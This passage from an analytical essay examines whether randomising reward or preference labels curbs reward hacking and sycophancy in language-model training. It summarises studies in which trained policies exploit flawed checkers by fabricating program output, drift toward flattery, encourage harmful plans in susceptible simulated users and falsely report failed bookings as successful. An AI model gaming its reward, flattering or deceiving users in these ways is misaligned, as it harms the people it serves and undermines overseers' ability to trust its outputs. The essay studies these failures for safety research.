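Random errors mostly slowed training, though OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. False positives that the models could learn to trigger did far more damage. When near misses earned a reward, almost every answer was earning one by about step 50. The models then stopped improving because there were hardly any differences in reward left to learn from.

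Rewarding "Certainly" and rewarding "python" had such different effects because each word came with different behaviour. A model rewarded for "Certainly" began an otherwise ordinary solution with the word, and the solution was often right. A model rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code that was never run, then made up the output. Training reinforced the whole response, including the invented number.

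Egashira and colleagues measure this association with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

$S_t$ is the set of answers containing the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is how far answer *y* stands above the average for its question when an accurate checker marks it. A negative value means that answers with the trigger tend to be worse than the others, much like a negative covariance in the normal example. They then trained OLMo many more times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

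| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The collapse came from "Reason step by", a phrase that was common and associated with bad answers. Early in training, an honest attempt earns a reward about one time in five, while an answer with the rewarded phrase earns it every time. If the phrase is common, training reinforces it at almost every step, along with whatever usually accompanies it. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" gave answers containing it a similar advantage but was less than half as common. Correct answers rarely contained it, so as training reinforced them, the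 phrase disappeared before the model learned to exploit it.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at first than when it accepted them on both sides. But training went worse, probably because the one-sided reward pushed the models toward answers that were consistently too high or too low.

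Systematic errors that reject correct answers were less harmful, because a policy can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector.

The main results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and the larger OLMo3-32B. But they depend on what a model already tends to write. An instruction-trained Qwen model never produced the word "python", so rewarding that word did no harm.

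The arithmetic test used planted flaws, but checkers with natural flaws can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a language model gave rewards for phrases typical of careful reasoning. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another study, incomplete software tests rewarded some wrong programs, but the policy didn't learn to produce more of them over 800 steps, and its accuracy on new problems didn't suffer. False positives are most dangerous when the policy can learn what triggers them and reliably produce those triggers.

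### A flaw that works only half the time

One of Egashira and colleagues' additional experiments seems to support adding noise. They made the "python" flaw unreliable, so that a wrong answer containing the word earned a reward only some of the time. When such answers were rewarded 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the flaw, and training went almost as well as with an accurate checker.

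The randomness in this experiment applied only to the flaw. Correct answers still earned their full reward every time. Uniform noise would have affected them as well, as the average rewards show:

| Answer | Flaw always works | Flaw works half the time | Flaw always works, with uniform flips at *f* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wrong, contains "python" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
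| Wrong, no trigger | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

When the flaw works half the time, a correct answer earns twice as much as an exploit on average. With uniform flips, a correct answer and an exploit still earn the same, and both earn more than an ordinary wrong answer. Raising the flip rate to one half would remove the advantage of exploiting the flaw, but only by making all three average rewards equal.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the result to the trigger's low conditional advantage. But that measure uses an accurate checker's marks, so it doesn't depend on how often the flawed checker gives a reward. The average reward for the exploit is what changed.

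An exploit with an average reward of 0.5 should still have earned more than honest attempts at first, when they were right only about 20% of the time. Most likely, the trigger didn't spread because accuracy passed 50% first, after which honest attempts earned more than the exploit. If the exploit worked 80% of the time, honest attempts would take longer to catch up, which fits Qwen's early fall and later recovery. If this explanation is right, a flaw that works half the time could still be worth exploiting on a task where the policy never gets more than half its answers right.

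A developer who wants to add noise only to the rewards a flaw produces has to know which rewards those are, and could then remove them instead. The developer can avoid this problem by sending randomly chosen answers to a reliable checker, which rejects exploits and still rewards correct answers, but this adds information rather than noise.

### Errors with extreme scores

Label noise can shrink the advantage of an exploit with an extremely high score proportionally more than that of a genuine improvement. Suppose one in a million of the base policy's responses contains a string of symbols that makes the reward model score it 20 higher than any other response. At an optimisation strength of β = 1, training multiplies the odds of such a response by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and the policy produces it 99.8% of the time. If flipping labels at a rate of *f* = 0.1 limits the reward gap to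 2.2, the odds rise only ninefold, to nine in a million. A genuine improvement with a reward gap of 1 keeps 78% of that gap, compared with 11% for the exploit.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains why extreme scores are especially dangerous. Errors are light-tailed if their extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, as with normal errors, and heavy-tailed if extreme values are more common than that. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, optimising harder raises quality without limit. If errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy and gaining no quality.

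A trained policy can raise its average reward while staying close to the base policy by very occasionally giving a response with an extreme score. Suppose scores above *t* have a probability of $1/t^3$ under the base policy, and the trained policy produces them with probability 5/*t*. These scores then add at least 5 to the average reward, whatever *t* is. At *t* = 100, the trained policy's KL distance from the base policy is about 0.49. At *t* = 10,000, it is only about 0.01, because 99.95% of responses are the same as before. A penalty on KL distance can't prevent this, but a limit on the score can, because it removes the extreme scores.

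This danger may be uncommon in current reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model would score as highly as possible. The best text they found scored only about 1.9 above average, and the base policy was very unlikely to produce it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would therefore have a KL distance of 13 from the base policy, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02. They couldn't search every possible text, and future reward models may behave differently. They suspect, too, that errors in real reward models depend on quality, in which case light tails don't guarantee a good result.

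Label smoothing is still a better way to cap extreme scores than flipping labels, but the cap doesn't prevent an exploit that creates a score gap of 1 or 2. Under strong optimisation, a gap that size is large enough for the exploit to dominate the policy's behaviour.

A more serious weakness is that labels limit the reward gap only between responses that raters compared. Suppose raters compare answers that differ in length by 100 words and always prefer the longer one. At *f* = 0.1, the reward model learns a gap of 2.2, which it may learn as 0.022 per extra word. A policy that adds 1,000 words then gains 22, even though no labelled pair exceeds the cap. Optimisation tends to produce such cases because it favours high-scoring responses, including those unlike any that raters compared. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that a reward model has to be reliable on the responses optimisation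 will lead to, and that fitting the existing labels well doesn't ensure this.

### Limiting the score itself

A developer can avoid that weakness by limiting the score after the reward model has produced it, since the limit then applies to every response, however unusual. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend replacing the score with

$$r_{\text{new}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

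where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the predicted probability that a rater would prefer the policy's response to the reference. It rises quickly at first and then levels off. Raising the score from equal to the reference to 2 above it adds 0.38 to the new reward, while going from 5 to 20 above it adds less than 0.01.

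They compared this method with others by training Gemma2-2B with PPO. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then judged the trained policies' responses against the model's responses before reinforcement learning. A length-adjusted win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
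| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid of the score minus the reference score | 70.8% |

The original score led to severe reward hacking, and clipping didn't prevent it, probably because the clipping range followed the average score, so the upper limit rose as the policy learned to score higher. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues reduced reward hacking by setting a fixed ceiling on the score. A stronger penalty for moving away from the base policy also reduced it, which suggests that some of the benefit came from optimising less.

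Some of the sigmoid's benefit also came from more stable training. PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions unreliable. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes any change that shrinks all rewards by the same factor.

Limiting the score can hide large differences that are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system rewarded for profit. If its reward is clipped, the system has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. The same problem arises for a chat model when one response is slightly awkward and another reveals somebody's home address. The sigmoid distinguishes degrees of harm better than a symmetrical cap only if the reference response is poor enough to leave room for lower scores.

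A limit on the reward also leaves an exploit ahead of an honest response if it was ahead before. If the padded answer that gained 22 from its extra words started level with the reference, it earns almost exactly 1 under the sigmoid, while an honest improvement worth 2 earns 0.88. At β = 2, the original scores would multiply the odds of the padded answer over the honest one by $e^{40}$. The sigmoid reduces this factor to about 1.27, which is a much weaker incentive but still favours padding.

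## Does noise reduce flattery and persuasion?

Some raters enjoy being agreed with, so flattery can earn a high score without any false labels. Whether noise reduces or worsens this problem depends on how strongly raters prefer agreement in different comparisons.

### How a liking for agreement reaches the policy

Shapira and colleagues trace how sycophancy passes from the labels to the trained policy. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the responses into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can.

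Let $a$ be the share of the base policy's responses that agree with the user. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing responses, $m_0$ the average over the corrective ones, and $Z$ the average over all of them. Training changes the share that agree by

$$\frac{a(1-a)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Agreement therefore becomes more common if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, which happens when agreeing responses are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones. If a model almost never agrees with the false belief, $a(1-a)$ is close to zero, so training has little agreement to amplify. When optimisation is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is roughly $1+\beta r$, so only the difference between the two groups' mean scores matters.

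That difference in mean scores comes from comparisons between an agreeing response and a corrective one. If raters prefer the agreeing response with probability *p*, the log-odds in its favour are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over all such pairs to get the tilt, which favours agreement when it is positive. If the raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the tilt equals the mean reward gap that a reward model learns from unlimited data.

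Agreement can have a negative tilt even if raters favor it in most comparisons. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a few comparisons where raters strongly disfavor agreement can outweigh many where they slightly favor it.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was similar for reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

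They then tested whether the tilt predicts what optimisation does, using best-of-N selection on responses from a different model. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the mean scores favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on prompts where the mean scores favoured correction.

The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style. The researchers got the two kinds of response by telling the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would favour the supportive responses even if it didn't reward agreement itself. The best-of-N test doesn't have this particular problem, because the model wrote those responses without being told to agree or disagree.

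### Noise can shrink the tilt or reverse it

If raters favour agreement in every comparison, flipping labels reduces the tilt but doesn't remove it, so the policy still becomes more sycophantic. Suppose 10% of the base policy's responses agree with a false belief, and raters prefer each of them to any corrective response 60% of the time. With clean labels, the tilt is 0.41, and training at β = 2 raises the share of agreeing responses from 10% to 20%. With uncorrected flips, the share rises to 17.5% at *f* = 0.1 and 14% at *f* = 0.25.

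When preferences are mixed, noise can reverse the tilt. Shapira and colleagues don't consider added noise, so this example applies their statistic to a new case with invented win rates. Suppose nine in ten corrections of the belief about muscle are curt, and raters prefer an agreeing response over a curt correction 60% of the time. The remaining tenth explain the mistake so well that raters prefer an agreeing response over them only 1% of the time.

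| Type of correction | Share of corrections | Agreement wins, clean labels | Log-odds | Agreement wins, *f* = 0.1 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 90% | 60% | 0.405 | 58% | 0.323 |
| Excellent | 10% | 1% | −4.595 | 10.8% | −2.111 |
| Average log-odds | | | −0.095 | | +0.079 |

With clean labels the tilt is −0.095, so weak optimisation makes the policy slightly less sycophantic. Flipping 10% of the labels makes the tilt positive, and a flip rate of about 2% is enough to reverse the sign. At 10%, the noise barely changes the narrow wins but cuts the large losses by more than half, because flips limit how large a gap can be.

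The reverse is just as possible, with noise removing a tilt toward agreement. Suppose raters prefer the correction 60% of the time against nine in ten agreeing responses, but the tenth is so charming that it beats the correction 99% of the time. The tilt toward agreement is then +0.095 with clean labels and −0.079 at *f* = 0.1, which favors the correction.

As the flip rate approaches one half, log-odds become nearly proportional to a response's lead over 50%, so the sign of the tilt depends on the average win rate. Agreement wins 54.1% of comparisons in the first example and 45.9% in the second. Noise makes training depend less on how strong preferences are and more on how often each response wins, which helps if the strongest preferences are for charming flattery and harms if they are for good corrections.

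Flipped preferences generally no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model. When preferences don't fit it, the average log-odds and the learned reward gap can have opposite signs, as in a case constructed by Shapira and colleagues. The reversal in the first example still occurs. If all agreeing responses are equally good and raters compare them only with corrections, the reward model can fit the flipped preferences and learns a gap of +0.079. If raters also compare corrections with each other, and half of the base policy's responses agree, the best-fitting gap is about +0.087.

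The direction of the tilt determines whether agreement rises or falls only under weak optimisation, where the effect is tiny. If a policy starts out agreeing half the time, training it on clean labels at β = 0.1 lowers agreement to 49.4%, while training with the flips raises it to 50.1%. At β = 2, the excellent corrections dominate, and agreement falls to 0.1% after training on clean labels but only to 12% with the flips. The noise no longer makes the policy more sycophantic than before training, but it leaves far more sycophancy than clean labels would. In the mirror case, agreement is 88% with the flips instead of 99.9%.

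Correcting for a known flip rate removes the reversal on average, because it recovers the original win rates of 60% and 1%. The correction may need a lot of data, though. With 1,000 comparisons against excellent corrections at *f* = 0.1, the corrected estimate of the 1% win rate has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, and an estimate of 3% would make the tilt positive again.

### How much sycophancy comes from preference labels?

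Real preferences for agreeable responses do look mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sorted the comparisons in three datasets by the kind of claim the user made, and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was +23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, and +3.4 in HH-RLHF, where crowd workers choose the more helpful response. It was −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Many of the positive margins in the data came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

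Random flips multiply each of these margins by 1 − 2*f*. At *f* = 0.25, +23.4 becomes +11.7 and −2.3 becomes about −1.2, so a margin based on win counts never changes sign. The tilt can change sign because it also depends on how strongly raters prefer each response, which these margins don't measure. A developer therefore can't tell from this data whether noise would push a reward model toward agreement or away from it.

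Adding noise to preference labels also can't affect sycophancy that a model acquired earlier. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. The benchmarks measured whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, or protected users' self-image. After instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

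These results don't entirely rule out human preferences as a cause. Developers used AI models to build most or all of the preference data for at least two of the three models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, so the results provide little evidence about what the models would have learned from people's own votes.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in OLMo 3. When the user objected to a correct answer to a factual question, the model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. On a different test of yielding to objections, Yang and colleagues found a rise only from 60.5% to 63.8% in the same model. The size of the effect evidently depends on the test, but the two groups agree on its direction, and both found that Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic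 after DPO.

Blank and colleagues traced most of the rise in OLMo 3 to pairs that no rater had judged. In each pair, the developers had labelled a response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred over one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model was generally better, but it was also 22.5 times as likely to give in when a user objected. OLMo picked up this tendency although hardly any of the examples showed a user objecting. Only 4% of the whole dataset was conversations with more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 examples.

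Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues reversed every label, the rate fell to 0.6%. Random flipping would presumably give a rate between the two. Across 15 pairs of source models, they found that the trained model's sycophancy rose with the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' rates. For this pair, that logarithm is 3.1. For datasets with several sources, they average the rates on each side. Applying that method to flipped labels lowers the logarithm to 1.0 at *f* = 0.25, so flipping a quarter of the labels might well reduce the effect considerably. But it would also label the small model's worse answers as preferred a quarter of the time, and weaken anything useful the pairs teach.

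Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 examples that a detection method had linked to sycophancy, and the rate of sycophancy barely changed. The tendency was spread thinly across the data, so the model could still learn it from the remaining examples. There was therefore no small set of bad examples that random flips might happen to neutralise.

### Why shared biases survive averaging

A reward model learns from thousands of raters, and their individual quirks largely cancel out. A bias that they share does not. If rater *i*'s judgement differs from the true quality by $b + u_i$, where *b* is common to everyone and $u_i$ is individual and averages zero, then the average error of *n* raters is

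$$b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

The second term shrinks as *n* grows, while *b* stays the same. Random numbers added to the judgements would be another individual term, so they would average out too.

Raters may share a bias because of their working conditions as well as who they are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful annotation work could shift what raters reward, for instance toward immediate emotional validation. They offer this as a hypothesis and haven't measured it. If working conditions changed every rater's judgement in the same direction, averaging their ratings wouldn't remove the change, even if the raters never influenced each other.

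Correlated errors make a dataset less informative than it looks. For example, if any two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.05, the average of 1,000 raters is about as precise as the average of 20 independent ones. Checking whether raters agree doesn't reveal the problem, because people who make the same mistake agree with each other.

Wen and colleagues found this pattern among the programmers who judged their model's code. In a pilot study, evaluators typically checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with whether the program was correct (0.49). To imitate these evaluators, the researchers trained the model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem.

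After this training, the share of the model's programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although hardly any more were correct. The share they misjudged rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The model wrote partly wrong programs that passed the evaluators' tests, and its code was harder to read. Flipping the rewards at random would have affected a program that passed only simple tests in the same way as a fully correct one.

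The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, so they had reason to be careful. The effect also appeared with another reward in the question-answering task. When Wen and colleagues used a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Their models had only 7 billion parameters and the evaluators had three to ten minutes per item, so the size of the effect may differ for newer models or evaluators with more time.

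Noise would reduce the reward for persuasion but not remove it. If a developer flipped such verdicts at *f* = 0.2 and used them as rewards, the 23.5-point rise in accepted wrong answers would shrink to 14.1 points, and the extra reward for a correct answer would shrink by the same factor.

Estimating where raters are unreliable is more selective than adding uniform noise, which can't distinguish reliable feedback from unreliable feedback. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, attributes reward models' preference for length and agreement partly to raters who lack the knowledge or time to judge facts. It adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. In a test with unreliable feedback, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods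 did.

### Policies that single out susceptible users

A policy can exploit a bias even if few users have it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in.

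Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This happened even when the model wasn't told outright that these users were gullible.

The rarity of susceptible users offers little protection because the policy can choose its response separately for each prompt, and the prompt includes clues about the user. Suppose susceptible users give a thumbs-up to encouragement 90% of the time and to a warning 30% of the time, while other users do so 10% and 70% of the time. Flipping all ratings at *f* = 0.25 gives these averages:

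| Type of user | Thumbs-up for encouragement | Thumbs-up for a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 70% | 40% |
| Other | 30% | 60% |

The best response for each type of user is the same as before. With the noise, learning about the 2% to the same precision would take about four times as many ratings, but a widely used product has plenty. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in April 2025, and 2% of that is 10 million people. Enough noise to hide the susceptible users' ratings from training would also hide the preferences of any other group that small, including people with a rare illness who need different advice.

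Hiding the clues about the user would work better than randomising the ratings. If the policy could not tell the two types of user apart, encouragement would earn a thumbs-up about 12% of the time overall and a warning 69%, so the majority's ratings would protect the minority. Similarly, Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. But in a real conversation, many of the clues are in what users write, which a model needs to read to help them.

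Information about users can increase flattery even without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Adding noise to the training labels would not remove the profile from the prompt.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the manipulation by having another model filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but sometimes made the behaviour subtler. In a booking task, the model trained without filtering learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, while the one trained with filtering learned to talk users out of booking. Mixing in safety data did little to stop harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. The model trained with a user population that was 2%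 susceptible scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of the users were simulated. It is uncertain whether 2% of real people would reward such responses, or whether a model could recognise those people as easily. The experiment does show that a policy can learn to exploit a small group of users if their ratings differ from other users' and their prompts reveal who they are.

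### What the GPT-4o episode shows about noise

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows that whatever noise its users' votes contained was not enough to prevent flattery, but it doesn't prove that noise can't prevent it. Human feedback is always noisy because raters often disagree, but this natural disagreement differs from flipping votes uniformly at random. OpenAI also hasn't published how noisy the votes were, and there was no comparison model trained on cleaner votes.

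Someone could reply that more noise would have been enough. That depends on where OpenAI had added it. The company's account is that the update combined several reward signals, and that the changes as a whole weakened the influence of the primary one, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose each signal comes from yes-or-no marks, and a flattering response scores 0.5 lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 0.8 higher on users' votes, after weighting. Flipping marks at *f* = 0.25 halves whichever difference it is applied to:

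| Where the developer adds the flips | Primary signal | Users' votes | Net reward for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | −0.5 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Users' votes only | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Both signals | −0.25 | +0.4 | +0.15 |
| Primary signal only | −0.25 | +0.8 | +0.55 |

Adding noise to the votes alone could therefore have prevented the problem, but only by reducing their influence. OpenAI could have achieved the same effect without losing information by halving the votes' weight. With noise in both signals, flattering answers would still have scored higher, and noise in the primary signal alone would have made the problem worse. A developer needs to know which signal favours flattery to decide where to add noise, and with that knowledge can simply change the weights instead.

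OpenAI's own explanation points to what the votes measured rather than how precisely they measured it. OpenAI wrote in its first post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user can sincerely like an answer today and be worse off for it. Randomising votes reduces the precision of the estimate of how much people like the answer today, and collecting more votes increases it.

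The same limitation affected the checks before release. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its other evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. Noisier user data might have made the company less confident, but it would not have shown that the problem was flattery.

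### Penalising agreement directly

Instead of weakening all preferences, a developer can subtract something from the score of responses that agree with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. On prompts where the user is mistaken, they replace the score *r* with

$$r_{\text{corr}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

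where *A* is 1 if the response agrees and 0 if it corrects the user. If training would not increase agreement, λ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the penalty brings the share of agreeing responses back to where it was in the base policy. They prove that, among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the base policy, this one is closest to the policy that ordinary training would produce.

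In the earlier example where raters preferred agreement 60% of the time in every comparison, training at β = 2 doubled the share of agreeing responses from 10% to 20%. A penalty of 0.41 on agreement kept the share at 10%. Flipping a quarter of the labels still let it rise to 14%, and also shrank the reward gaps between good and bad corrections, which the penalty leaves unchanged.

Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this exact correction in training, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of compute, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief, which prevents sycophancy from increasing on average.

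The penalty stops sycophancy from growing but does not reduce the sycophancy a model already has. If Yang and colleagues are right that most sycophancy appears before preference training, a developer would need a larger penalty than the formula gives, or better data at the earlier stages, to reduce it.

The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to tell which beliefs are false. Penalizing all agreement would discourage a model from confirming users' correct beliefs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader that assesses both whether a claim needs correcting and how the response handles it. It matched expert judgements on 92.9% of 99 test items that had not been given to it as examples.

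A detector with a small error rate on a test may still fail in training, because the policy can learn which kinds of agreement the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues note that people often imply a belief without stating it, and that a model can endorse one softly through selective framing. Suppose that the 10% of responses that agree in the earlier example are made up of 8% that agree openly and 2% that agree through hints the detector always misses. With the same penalty of 0.41, open agreement stays at about 8%, but hinted agreement rises to 4.4%. A larger penalty would eliminate open agreement but leave hinted agreement at nearly 5%.

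If the detector instead missed one in five agreeing responses at random, regardless of wording, the average penalty would be a fifth too small, and the developer could compensate by raising λ by a quarter. Raising λ would not help if the detector always missed the same kind of flattery, because that flattery would receive no penalty at any λ.

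## Which uses of randomness do weaken the incentive to manipulate?

Flipping labels at random reduces the reward for manipulation and the reward for good work together. Some other uses of randomness discourage manipulation more than good work, either by making manipulation a net loss or by preventing it from influencing the judgement that sets the reward.

### Rules that people pay to game

University applicants can raise their SAT scores through test preparation without becoming more likely to succeed at university. Strategic classification is the problem of choosing a decision rule when people can game it in this way. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that a randomised rule can be more accurate than any fixed one.

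In a simple version of their model, half of the applicants are qualified. An unqualified applicant can pass for a qualified one by giving up 0.5, on a scale where certain acceptance is worth 1. If the university accepts everyone who looks qualified, all the unqualified applicants fake, so it accepts everyone and is right about only half of them. If it also accepts a random half of the applicants who look unqualified, faking raises an applicant's chance from 50% to 100%. That gain is worth 0.5, no more than the applicant gives up, so nobody fakes. The university is then right about all the qualified applicants and half of the others, or 75% overall.

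Ordinary noise would work equally well here. If the university reversed a quarter of its decisions at random, it would accept 75% of the applicants who look qualified and 25% of the rest. An applicant would again gain 0.5 by faking, and the university would again be right 75% of the time. So ordinary noise can deter manipulation if manipulation has a downside that the noise doesn't reduce.

The benefit depends on the size of that cost. If faking costs *c*, the university's accuracy in this example is at most (1 + *c*)/2, which is only 52.5% at *c* = 0.05. Braverman and Garg prove a general version of this result for efficiency, which they define as accuracy minus what qualified people spend on gaming. Lowering the cost of gaming never raises the efficiency of the best rule and usually reduces it.

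A policy incurs very little penalty for padding an answer or flattering a user, other than the penalty for moving away from the base policy. That penalty doesn't deter manipulation in the way that a fee deters an applicant from faking. An applicant who fakes at all pays the full fee, but a policy can make flattery only slightly more likely, and for a small enough shift the penalty is always smaller than the gain in reward. If manipulation earns any extra reward, the policy therefore moves some way towards it, and noise only reduces how far it moves.

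A developer could subtract a penalty for length from the score. If padding adds 0.3 to the score and the penalty for the extra words is 0.2, padding raises the total. Flipping a quarter of the labels roughly halves small reward gaps, so padding would add only 0.15 and lower the total. But the noise would also discourage a useful explanation of the same length that added 0.3. Doubling the penalty would discourage both without any noise.

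Preventing gaming doesn't always require randomness, either. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, people have scores from 1 to 100, those with 50 or more are qualified, and each extra point costs a third of what admission is worth. A fixed cut-off of 52 admits exactly the qualified people, because someone at 49 would need three more points, which would cost as much as admission is worth. But people at 50 and 51 must also raise their scores to get in, even though they are already qualified. And the cut-off can't be raised if only people at the top of the scale are qualified, as in the first example.

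The deterrent works only if whoever sets the rule keeps to it. Once nobody fakes, the university can see who is qualified, and it would do better to accept exactly those people. Applicants who expect this will fake after all. Braverman and Garg prove that every randomised rule that beats the best fixed rule on accuracy has this weakness. Preference data has a similar problem, because a developer who corrects for the flip rate restores the full reward gap, and with it the full incentive to manipulate.

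Braverman and Garg suggest that committing to noisy information is easier than committing to a lottery, because a university that never sees exact scores can't go back to using them. They give an example in which a fixed rule applied to noisy scores is more accurate than any fixed rule applied to exact ones.

### Drawing the rule at random

A decision-maker can also keep several rules and pick one at random for each decision. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, point out that the best random mix of rules can never do worse than the best single rule, because a mix can be set to always pick the same rule. They prove that the best mix does strictly better when the best single rule makes some mistakes and there are at least two equally good rules that people can't game at the same time. People then have to choose which rule to game, and some decide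 that the gamble isn't worth the effort.

The second condition is the difficult one for a policy. Suppose a developer has two reward models and draws one at random for each response. If one adds 1 to the score of a padded answer and the other subtracts 1, padding gains nothing on average. But if one overrates padding by 1 and the other overrates flattery by 1, the policy can pad and flatter in the same response and score an extra 1 whichever model is drawn.

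Even where the two models' flaws conflict, choosing between the models at random has no advantage over averaging their scores. A university needs a lottery to produce anything between acceptance and rejection, but a reward can take any value. Training follows the average reward, so averaging the scores creates the same incentive with less sampling error.

Hiding a rule also makes gaming uncertain, but it can backfire. Geary and Gouk cite work by Ghalme and colleagues in which hiding the rule, so that people had to infer it from past decisions, sometimes made the decision-maker considerably less accurate. Braverman and Garg also doubt that such rules stay secret. Secrecy offers even less protection against a policy in training, because every score the policy receives is evidence of what the reward model rewards.

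### Choosing at random among high-scoring options

An agent can also randomize its choice of action while the reward stays unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward sometimes differs from the true one. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. An agent that always seeks the highest observed reward will stay in the shower.

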